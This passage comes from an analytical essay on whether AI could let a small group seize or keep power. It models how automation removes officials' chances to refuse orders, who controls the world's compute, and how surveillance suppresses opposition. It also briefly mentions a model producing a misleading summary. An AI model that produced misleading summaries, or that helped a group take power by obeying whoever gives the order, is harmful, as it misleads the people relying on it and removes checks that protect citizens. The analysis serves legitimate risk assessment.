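| The ruler replaces his own allies | AI that can manage, negotiate and command | No |
| Loyal AI replaces officials | AI that can exercise an official's judgement | Only for routine tasks |
| The state uses powers it had left idle for lack of staff | Cheap searching, sorting and drafting | Largely, if people act on the results |
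| Fewer officials are in a position to refuse | Software that carries out a step without a clerk | Yes, for that step |

Governments often have too few staff to make full use of their legal powers. Suppose a tax office can examine 500 returns a year. With software it might examine every return and give its inspectors only the files of opposition donors. The software lets each cooperative official do more, but the government still needs inspectors to open the cases and a court to uphold them.

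Automating a step can also remove an opportunity to object. Suppose three clerks used to approve each pension suspension. Any of them might have asked why a retired judge's pension was being suspended. Once the step is automated, nobody may ask until the judge complains. Forethought is especially concerned about losing these opportunities in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. This part of the argument requires only software that does the clerks' job adequately and obeys whoever gives the order, not AI that outperforms every human expert.

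The authors also wrote that the AI systems of early 2025 were too limited to assist significantly with coups. That judgement is poor evidence about whether later systems could.

### What a refusal rate implies

A simple calculation makes reducing staff look extremely powerful. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a plan needs *N* people, that each refuses with a probability of 1 per cent, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

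0.99^*N*.

The probability is about 2 in a billion for 2,000 people and about 82 per cent for 20. On these figures alone, software that cut the staff from 2,000 to 20 would turn an almost impossible plan into a likely success.

But the calculation assumes that a single refusal ruins the plan. This may be reasonable during secret preparation, when one person who goes to the police can expose everybody, but it doesn't fit most government work. If a ministry orders 2,000 clerks to stop paying certain pensions and 20 refuse, their colleagues can usually process the files.

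Suppose instead that the plan can succeed even if up to 5 per cent of its staff refuse. With 2,000 people, it fails only if more than 100 refuse. The expected number of refusals is 20, so success is almost certain. With 20 people, it fails if more than one refuses, and the chance of success is about 98 per cent. The larger staff is now slightly safer for the group, because the share of people who refuse varies less in a larger staff.

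The result is also very sensitive to the refusal rate. With 2,000 people and the same 5 per cent tolerance, the plan succeeds about 99 per cent of the time if each person has a 4 per cent chance of refusing, but only about 3 per cent of the time if that chance is 6 per cent. Nobody can predict that precisely how many people will refuse an unprecedented order, and the rate will depend on what they are told to do. Staff who would never help to close a parliament may carry out a long series of smaller instructions that each look lawful, especially if they come from an elected president.

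People also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Imagine that every refusal prompts, on average, *r* further refusals, and that each of those has the same effect. If *r* is below 1 and the staff is large, an initial 20 refusals grow to about

20 / (1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 40, below the plan's limit of 100. At *r* = 0.8 it is exactly 100, and at 0.9 it is 200. If *r* is 1 or more, refusals can spread through most of the staff. Obedience can spread in the same way, as Singh's officers show. A clerk who would have refused may comply after seeing everyone else at their desks. The outcome can therefore be more extreme than the independent calculation suggests, with either very few refusals or very many.

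The total also doesn't show that some people are harder to replace than others. Suppose ten of the 2,000, such as the engineers who can restore the payment system after a failure, cannot be replaced at short notice. They understand what the order means and face prosecution if it fails, so each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Making the other 1,990 more obedient, or dismissing 1,900 clerks among them, would not raise it.

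### Making the count

The assessor can now estimate whose cooperation a particular group would need in a particular country. The procedure has five steps:

1. State what the group has to control and for how long.
2. List the functions this requires, both to take power and to keep it.
3. Count the staff who perform each function now, including those who work for suppliers.
4. Remove the posts whose routine work existing software could do reliably, and add the people needed to run and check that software.
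5. Divide the remaining people into those who must act and those who only have to stand aside. Note which of them the group could replace, how many refusals each function could absorb, and whose refusal others would notice.

The list should include people who don't work for the state. A government relies on banks, electricity companies and telephone operators, and on taxpayers for income. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing revolutionary pressure tended to restrict public goods, including freedom of assembly, and become more authoritarian if much of their money came from oil, minerals or foreign aid. Such income requires little work from citizens. Governments that faced the same pressure without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. The assessor can therefore give taxpayers less weight where the state does not depend on their work.

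Removing posts from the count in step 4 requires evidence that the software can do the job, ideally from an office that already uses it this way. A demonstration or a minister's promise to halve the staff is not enough. For armed forces, the best evidence is measured cuts in military posts. The system should also pass the four-part test of intention, detection, exclusive obedience and stopping, because a program that fails it might not do what the group wants, just as a clerk might refuse.

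The next table applies the procedure to an imaginary small country whose president wants to stay in office illegally for a year. All the figures are invented, and a real count would need many more functions.

| Function | Staff now | Staff left after automation | Of those left, people who must act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paying salaries and pensions | 1,200 | 60 | 60 |
| Sorting intelligence reports | 800 | 80 | 80 |
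| Collecting taxes | 3,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Policing | 9,000 | 8,700 | 1,000 |
| Military force | 12,000 | 11,500 | 300 |
| Prosecutions and courts | 1,000 | 700 | 200 |
| Running computers and networks | 300 | 350 | 350 |
| **Total** | **27,300** | **22,290** | **2,890** |

Automation cuts the number of people needed to pay salaries and sort reports by 93 per cent, but it cuts the total staff by only 18 per cent, because most of the staff are police officers and soldiers, and software does little to reduce their work. The number of people who run the computers rises, and they become harder to replace as other offices come to depend on them.

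The last column makes the president's position look much easier because automation cuts the number of people who must act to 2,890. Without it, the same plan would need about 6,800, assuming that all the clerical, tax and computing staff had to take part. But the lower figure also assumes that another 19,400 people, most of them armed, stand aside for a year. In this example, that assumption matters far more than the 5,010 posts that software removes.

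## Measuring who holds the computing power

A group that wants to control a country needs machines as well as people. The 350 computer staff in the invented country would look after equipment that one company owns, another may rent, and several more made. To find out how few people could direct that equipment, an assessor first measures each company's share of each layer of the computing stack, then works out who gives the orders inside the companies with the largest shares.

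### Shares by layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in most of the layers with the same index, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market. A single firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, while ten firms with 10 per cent each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

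Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimates of who owns the AI chips that companies have already bought. Epoch, a research institute, attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres. The table's row on chip ownership uses Epoch's data, and the other rows come from Akimitsu.

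| Layer | Largest holders | Index |
|---|---|---:|
| Lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Not available |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
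| AI chips | One firm, 86% | Not available |
| Cloud services | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Five firms, 71% | About 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Use of leading models | Largest provider, 19% | 1,149 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration is modest among models and cloud services but rises steeply further up the supply chain, towards machinery and raw materials. For example, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chip-makers need in tiny amounts.

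The most concentrated layers are among the least important for the strict claim, because existing chips keep working even if supplies from those layers stop. ASML's managers also could not use their monopoly to run a model or read a tax record.

Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. The cloud index is based on revenue rather than capacity. The figure for models covers only requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenAI has around a billion users, most of whom have no reason to use OpenRouter, so the largest provider's true share could be much higher than 19 per cent.

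Akimitsu's figure of 86 per cent for AI chips does not match Epoch's data either. Google's own chips (TPUs) make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute, so no other designer can account for 86 per cent of it. The figure probably covers chips sold on the open market, which would exclude those Google makes for itself.

### Why a few firms hold so much

A developer has to pay for training a model before it has any customers, and each customer then adds little to the cost. If training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year, the average cost in the first year is $1,010 per customer with one million customers and $20 with 100 million. Economists call this fall in average cost an *economy of scale*. A smaller rival with an equally good model could not match the larger firm's price without losing money.

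Companies also benefit from *economies of scope* when they can use the same asset for several purposes. Google can move chips between its search engine, advertising, AI laboratory and cloud customers, so it has less reason to leave them idle. Akimitsu cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025), who find that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models towards concentration.

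*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, the models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Large firms can also reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

Ownership data are consistent with this account. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. But renting lets a newcomer avoid much of the fixed cost. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest users of AI chips while owning very few, because cloud companies were willing to rent to them.

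A high concentration index does not show that the leading firms can make anyone obey them. Akimitsu notes the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure even of market power, since firms may have won more customers by being efficient. It is an even less reliable measure of political power.

### A worked example: who owns AI chips

An assessor can calculate the index for chip ownership from published estimates. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at a standard kind of low-precision arithmetic. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for each of the five largest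 owners, which are rounded here.

| Owner | Capacity (million H100e) | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| **Total** | **14.25** | **71.25%** | **1,239** |

The other 28.75 per cent belongs to many owners whose individual shares are mostly unknown. If those shares are all tiny, their squares add almost nothing and the index is about 1,239. Oracle ranks fifth, so none of these owners should hold more than 5 per cent. The index would therefore be highest if five of them held 5 per cent each and one held 3.75 per cent, which would add 139 and bring it to 1,378.

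Ownership of AI chips is therefore about as concentrated as a market of seven or eight equally sized firms. Errors in the data have little effect on this result. Epoch's interval for Google's TPU capacity runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, and using either end instead of the central estimate moves the lower figure to about 1,140 or 1,320.

### What each choice of measure hides

The index is much higher if the assessor counts countries instead of firms. The five American companies together hold 71 per cent, which contributes 71² = 5,041. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, which adds about 25. Akimitsu finds a similar difference among the developers of leading models. The index was around 490 by firm in 2025 and about 5,539 by country in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year.

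Which figure to use depends on who is trying to take control. A group inside Google faces several rivals with comparable machines. A group that already commands the American government may be able to instruct all five companies, so the figure by country describes its position better, assuming the companies would comply.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its chips are. American companies build many data centres abroad, and Epoch's ownership data do not include locations. A small country's tax office may run on machines that a foreign company owns and keeps in a third country. The small country's president could not simply send police to the building, but someone abroad might be able to shut the system down. Denmark is among the countries looking to move work away from American providers, according to Network World.

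The estimate of China's share is probably too low because it leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even several times that number would be small compared with the millions that American companies own.

#### Owners and renters

The company that owns a chip often isn't the one that decides how to use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

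| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI probably had more compute available than Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, even though Google owns the most compute and OpenAI owns very little. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between DeepMind and services such as search and advertising.

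The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or about 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch estimates were in operation at the time. The rest is not necessarily spread among many owners. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. This use may matter more to the strict claim than Meta's research on new models.

A developer that rents computing power decides what runs on it from day to day, but the owner can usually shut the machines down. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips that belongs to its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. An assessor who counts that capacity as Anthropic's should also record that a rival could withdraw it. Some arrangements give the developer even less control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models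 for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors may own part of a data centre that its figures assign to one technology company, and that a company may have pledged its chips as security for a loan. Neither arrangement lets the investors or lenders direct the machines in a crisis.

#### Old chips and new ones

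Ownership shares can become outdated quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that held 30 per cent at the start of the year and bought nothing would have ended it with about 10 per cent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia was already making most of its AI revenue from a newer chip, the B300, while the H100 brought in less than 10 per cent.

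The ranking also depends on which chips are counted. Google is the largest owner overall because of its TPUs, but a ranking based only on purchases from Nvidia would put Microsoft far ahead of it. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Microsoft accounts for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, against roughly 13 per cent for Meta and 9 per cent each for Google and Amazon.

Some of the chips in the total may not be in use yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million. Correcting for this delay would reduce the totals of recent buyers most, since their chips are the most likely to be uninstalled.

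The unit is only a rough guide. Epoch AI warns that two chips with the same peak speed may differ in memory and software, so one can be much more useful for a particular job. The data also omit the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch thinks there are few of them.

#### AI chips and ordinary computers

Much of the computing that the strict claim relies on does not need AI chips. Payrolls, land registers and bank transfers run on ordinary servers. According to Synergy Research Group figures in the Network World article, hyperscale operators hold 48 per cent of the world's total data-centre capacity, and organisations keep another 32 per cent on their own premises, down from 56 per cent in 2018.

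World totals of computing power are only a starting point. A cloud company doesn't control the computing of a finance ministry that runs its own servers, however many AI chips the company owns. The assessor has to list the offices that matter in the country and find out whose machines each one uses.

### How many people hold the votes

Each share of computing power belongs to a company, but the strict claim is about people. Public companies publish a *proxy statement* before each annual meeting, setting out who can vote and on what. The assessor can use this and the meeting's results to work out whether anyone has a majority of the votes.

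Some founders control a majority of the votes with a small part of the shares, because their shares carry ten votes each. If a fraction *b* of the voting shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, the ten-vote shares have

10*b* / (1 + 9*b*)

of all the votes. This passes one half when *b* passes 1/11, so a founder who owns every ten-vote share needs only about 9 per cent of the voting shares to outvote everyone else.

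Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has shares of this kind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52 per cent of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* by PRI, a network of investors. Neither has a majority alone, so they have to agree. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* lists both among the ten candidates for the board.

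At Meta, one person is enough. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives Mark Zuckerberg more than 61 per cent of the votes, and the figures from the 2026 annual meeting provide a check. Meta (2026) reported that holders of 1,758,006,749 shares with one vote each and 342,307,492 shares with ten votes each took part, in person or by proxy. Those shares carry

1,758,006,749 + 10 × 342,307,492 = 5,181,081,669 votes.

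The votes present at Meta's annual meeting numbered about 5.18 billion. Meta said this was 92.19 per cent of all votes, so the total was about 5.62 billion. *Meta AGM Results* puts Zuckerberg's votes at 3,418,879,127, a count taken from the proxy statement. That is 60.8 per cent of all votes and 66 per cent of those present.

Other shareholders cannot remove this advantage without Zuckerberg's agreement. A proposal to change Meta's share structure failed in 2026 with 26.5 per cent of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than three-quarters of the remaining votes were in favour.

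Page, Brin and Zuckerberg therefore hold voting majorities in two companies that own a little over a third of the world's AI compute. To control a majority of it, a group would also need machines owned by other companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon, where no individual has a majority of the votes. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, has a very large holding in that company, but it is also less than half.

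The result is different if we count chief executives, because three people run the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own about 11 million of the 20 million H100e, or 55 per cent. Their chief executives can give orders without waiting for a shareholders' meeting, while a controlling shareholder normally has to act through the board, which can replace an executive who refuses.

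Neither count shows that three people could use the machines to take power. The executives would have to trust one another even though their companies compete, and each would need engineers to carry out an order that might be plainly illegal. The shareholders are in a weaker position because they would also need an executive to cooperate. Voting control is most useful for identifying who could replace a chief executive who refused to take part, and how quickly.

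### The argument that position matters more than capacity

None of these ownership figures include phones and personal computers. *Electric Barons* (Elloi, 2018) argues that these devices together probably have more computing power than all the world's servers, but that servers control almost everything people do with them. If this is right, a group's share of computing capacity is a poor guide to how much power it has.

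Elloi estimates that there are 100 million servers in use, based on annual sales of about 25 million server processors and a working life of four years. Elloi assumes that an average server is between 10 and 100 times as powerful as a smartphone, which makes the servers equivalent to between 1 billion and 10 billion phones. Elloi compares this with at least 5 billion other devices, of which 2.5 billion are smartphones.

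The devices have five times the servers' capacity at the lower end and only half at the upper end, so Elloi's figures do not show which has more. Personal computers are more powerful than phones, which strengthens the argument somewhat.

The explanation of how servers gain control does not depend on the total. Most home devices have no permanent public address, and the network discards messages they are not expecting. Elloi compares this to an apartment building where the desk clerk throws away every parcel a resident has not announced in advance. Two people therefore usually have to exchange messages through the same server, whose owner can see when each is active and can refuse to serve either one.

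IPv6, a newer addressing system, has been available since 1998 and has enough addresses for every device. Elloi says that internet providers often restrict it or forbid their customers to run servers, and concludes that the dependence is largely a political choice. As further evidence, Elloi points out that companies moved their storage into individual countries when governments required it, without apparent harm to the services. But this is weak support for the idea that households could do the same, because a national data centre has professional staff, reliable power and thousands of machines.

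Elloi also argues that a person's own device has more capacity than the small share of a server that each user gets. That is plausible for email or maps, but AI chips have changed the comparison for large models.

AI chips may not have changed the overall balance of computing power. If manufacturers have sold the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, and people own about 5 billion phones and other devices, the two groups have equal computing power when the average device is 1/250 as fast as an H100. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second, so the average device would need to perform about 8 trillion. Some recent phones have AI processors rated faster than this, but older and cheaper phones are much slower, so either group could have more computing power in total.

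But phones cannot easily combine their capacity. The largest models do not fit in a phone's memory. A data centre divides such a model among many chips, which continually exchange results over very fast connections. Phones spread across a city would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. Someone who sends a question to a large model briefly uses several chips, each far faster than a phone. For this kind of work, the owner of a concentrated stock of chips has an advantage that millions of separate devices cannot match.

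Elloi's argument still applies to much of what a controlling group would want. A telephone company with hardly any AI chips can see who calls whom. A bank's payment system needs little computing power to refuse a transfer. But a company that rents 100,000 AI chips to film studios may learn nothing useful about the population. The assessor should therefore record how much connected computing each holder can direct, and which messages, payments and log-ins have to pass through its machines.

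### What spreads the advantage

Owning many chips is less of an advantage if other people can obtain similar models, which open-weight models make possible. Epoch describes open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek as not too far behind the best in quality, and a separate Epoch estimate from May 2026 put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

If open models lag the best closed ones by only months, the president's opponents have some protection against a plan that takes years. Suppose a president uses the best closed model to search opposition donors' tax returns for irregularities. Within a few months, the donors' lawyers may have a model good enough to check the accusations. Newspapers and foreign governments can catch up in the same way, so the president cannot rely on having better software for a whole term.

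The lag gives no protection in a crisis that lasts a week. For example, officers who have to decide on the night of a coup which reports are genuine can't use a model released four months later.

Publishing a model also does not give people the machines or records they need to use it. If the president has 100,000 chips and the opposition has 1,000 of the same kind, both may run the same model, but the president's side can do about a hundred times as much work with it. The opposition may be able to check one donor's tax return, but it cannot search everyone's because only the tax office has them.

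Open-weight models can also help a group trying to take control, since no supplier can withdraw a ministry's own copy. If these models lag only slightly behind closed ones, AI company executives have less control, and a government can more easily avoid their restrictions. The lag will stay short only if developers keep publishing their models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, so decisions by a few Chinese companies, or by their government, could greatly affect the lag.

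Falling prices also make AI available to more people. Epoch estimates that AI chips have delivered about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing halves in a little over two and a half years. The cost of a given capability can fall faster, because developers also find ways to get the same results from smaller models.

Prices do not fall steadily, however. Demand raised the hourly rent of AI chips by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A small organisation that needs computing during a shortage may have to compete with companies that reserved it long before.

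Cheaper computing has the greatest effect on tasks of a fixed size. A country of ten million people has roughly the same number of faces to match and tax returns to read every year, so a government that could not afford to process them all in 2026 may be able to do so easily a few years later. Its opponents can buy cheaper chips too, but that does not give them access to the cameras or the tax returns.

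## Estimating what surveillance does to opposition

Cameras and tax returns help a controlling group only if they weaken its opponents. Many long-lived autocracies watch their people closely, but secure rulers also find it easier to pay for surveillance, and some of them might have lasted just as long without it. Nervous rulers can make surveillance look less effective than it is. If police buy more cameras wherever they expect trouble, the places with the most cameras will also have the most protests, even if every camera helps the police.

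A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places could therefore overstate or understate the effect of surveillance on opposition. Researchers have tried to separate cause from effect by looking for differences in surveillance that had little to do with how secure the rulers already were. The best evidence comes from China, Syria and East Germany.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

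In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied Chinese prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county. They compared news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition software. A city police department in Heilongjiang province signed one of these contracts in 2018 for a system covering at least 30 million people.

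When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition software in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it. Because the police were mostly reacting to unrest, a simple comparison of purchases and unrest would make the software look useless or even harmful.

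To get round this, the researchers needed a cause of unrest that the police could not influence, and they chose the weather. A statistical program searched 18 weather measurements, and combinations of them, for conditions in which unrest became more likely. It also took account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then asked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model is

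unrest = *a* × weather − *b* × weather × equipment + other factors.

Here "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, and "equipment" is the facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. When all variables are measured in standard deviations, *a* is 0.918 and *b* is 0.227. One standard deviation more equipment reduces the effect of the weather from 0.918 to 0.691, about a quarter. If favourable weather would normally add 40 incidents, it would add about 30 with the extra equipment.

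That estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from almost no reduction to about a half. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe it as a half, but their coefficients imply about 60 per cent. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect.

The main weakness is that the equipment was not distributed at random, so a prefecture that bought more of it may also have improved its policing in other ways. The researchers found that AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply have both new technology and little unrest. Past unrest, police recruitment and local politicians' career prospects did not explain the result either.

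However, in the model that combines cameras and facial recognition, prefectures with more of both had *more* unrest in average weather. The model predicts less unrest there only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than usual. Perhaps this is because troubled places bought more equipment, a problem the study was designed to avoid. The study also counts a march of 30 people the same as a march of 30,000, although the larger one is a much greater threat to a government.

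A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were recruiting fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This suggests that the software replaced some patrol work but needed people to interpret its results. Slower recruitment is weaker evidence that fewer police are needed than a cut in the total force would be, so an assessor should not remove many police posts from the count of people whose cooperation a group needs.

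### What police do with the information

Protests can become less common because police arrest the organisers, people are afraid, or the government gives them something they want. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes arrests more attractive to a dictator than concessions. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to spend widely on welfare and public services to keep the mildly dissatisfied from joining a protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, locking them up costs less than this spending.

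Xu tested this argument using the Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that the central government introduced in stages. Its first phase linked databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on the police's list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

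The comparison uses a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose security spending rises by 30 per cent in counties that receive the system and by 20 per cent in similar counties that do not. The system's estimated effect is the extra 10 percentage points, assuming spending would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups.

About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Xu estimates that counties in those prefectures later spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others. A second model, which allows for the possibility that earlier spending influenced which prefectures finished first, puts the increase at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The spending data end in 2007, so they cover only two years after completion.

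Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with the system. Including a small and statistically uncertain shortfall in education, the lost growth was about 1.6 times the extra spending on security, so the counties had done more than move money from welfare to the police, as Xu's theory predicts.

For the second phase, Xu used human rights organisations' lists of political prisoners. The roughly 660 counties that piloted the cameras each detained about 0.1 more activists a year. The average across all counties was 0.13, so this is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only about 63 more recorded detentions a year across the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher because the lists are incomplete.

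The ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across China's provinces to demonstrate the cameras, and previous political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. This makes it less likely that the ministry just picked the most troubled places. But by 2017, the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

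A rise in arrests also does not show that opposition fell. Police may have found more of the organisers, or they may have widened their definition of an organiser. The increase remained when Xu left out arrests connected with online activity, which is some evidence against the possibility that police widened the definition based on what people read or wrote online.

The Golden Shield also needed people. Somebody had to put the petitioner on the list, and an officer had to go to the station. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe surveillance under Xi as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. A group that copied the databases and cameras without those organisations would have only part of the Chinese system.

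#### Internet access and killing in Syria

A government fighting a civil war may use the same kind of information to decide whom to kill. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) compares internet access in different parts of Syria with the way government forces killed people there. Gohdes used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings into targeted ones, such as the execution of a particular activist, and untargeted ones, such as a death in the shelling of a district.

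Where the government left the internet on, a larger share of the killings were targeted. In an early version of the analysis, presented at a hackers' conference, Gohdes (2014) put the share at about one in four where people had full access. She attributes this to the government being able to read what its opponents wrote and so identify them. The Syrian government had long used telecommunications to spy on its population, as she points out in Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*.

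The main weakness of the comparison is that the government chose where to cut the connection. Shutdowns coincided with heavier violence, especially where opposition forces were challenging the government. Shelling in those places would have raised the share of untargeted deaths even if the internet had made no difference to the government's intelligence. Activists may also have found it harder to document individual killings without a connection.

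If Gohdes is right, a government has to choose between disrupting its opponents' communications and listening to them, because it can't get the full benefit of both in the same place at once. A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to organise, but it also stops the police from learning names by listening in. A controlling group that owned the telephone network would face the same choice.

#### A list of voters in Venezuela

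Surveillance can also work through employers and officials. Xu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues on Venezuela, where several million people had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez through a recall vote. In 2004 the government identified them, and officials received a simple program called Maisanta to look up names. People on the list later saw their earnings fall by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

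The software was a searchable list, far simpler than facial recognition. It was dangerous because people in government offices were willing to use it. Venezuela still held competitive elections, so this case is more relevant to a democracy than the Chinese studies are. But the research measured harm to individual voters and did not establish how much the list helped Chávez stay in office.

### What a network of informers leaves behind

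Before computers could be used to monitor people, governments relied on informers. In the 1980s, about 1 per cent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi surveillance affected people after German reunification. The central government in East Berlin made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office had considerable freedom in how it watched its area. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have the same laws but very different numbers of informers.

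A county's Stasi office might still have recruited more informers because local people were already hostile or suspicious. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then compared people in neighbouring counties.

An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations, reduced monthly income by €84 and increased the time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Interest and participation in politics fell too. These estimates depend on neighbouring counties having been otherwise similar. The government wanted to group certain industries together when it drew the district borders in 1952, which could have made neighbouring counties different, but it seldom succeeded.

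The results cannot show whether informers kept the government in power. The East German state had one of the densest informer networks in history, but it collapsed in every county at once, so comparing counties cannot show how long it would have survived with fewer informers. Surveillance was also only one of several things holding the state together. Its years of relative stability followed the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, which stopped dissatisfied people from leaving.

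The possible effects of computers matter most for judging the strict claim. A ruler who replaces informers with cameras needs fewer people to betray their neighbours, and citizens may notice the surveillance less. Xu thinks this reduces the social harm of surveillance and avoids creating a large secret police that could threaten the ruler. The Stasi study did not examine digital surveillance, so it does not establish either advantage.

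### What language models add

Facial recognition can identify a person in a photograph, but much of a government's information is in ordinary language, such as complaints, interview notes, police reports and messages. The Golden Shield's internet tools looked for keywords, so they could miss people who called a demonstration a picnic. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to guess that "picnic" means a demonstration.

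A model can also help to link records. Suppose a police officer writes in a report that a nurse lent her blue car to the organiser of a march. The model can extract the occupation, the car and the event, and another program can then search the hospital payroll and the vehicle register for a match. This is easier once a government has merged its databases, as parts of the US government have begun to do.

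A language model could save a great deal of labour. If a ministry has 10 million pages of reports and a person needs three minutes to read each page, reading them all takes 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The ministry might never have attempted it. With a language model, storage and access may become the main limits, and governments can rent storage, as Israel's Unit 8200 did from Microsoft.

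METR's review of the Hugging Face transcripts is a documented example of this kind of reading, though it had nothing to do with policing. METR's model produced a misleading summary, and a ministry searching for organisers could easily act on a similar one. For example, police looking for a nurse who owns a blue car may visit the wrong person if two nurses fit that description.

The causal studies don't measure how much language models reduce opposition, because their data are too old. The contracts in the facial-recognition study end in 2019, and Xu's prisoner records end in 2017. An assessor can use the studies to estimate the effect of cameras, face matching and linked databases, but should treat any further effect from language models as an assumption.

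### A screening calculation

Organisers are so rare that nearly everyone mass screening software flags will be innocent. Some people conclude that mass screening cannot work, but that depends on how much it costs to check the flags. The following illustration estimates this cost with invented figures.

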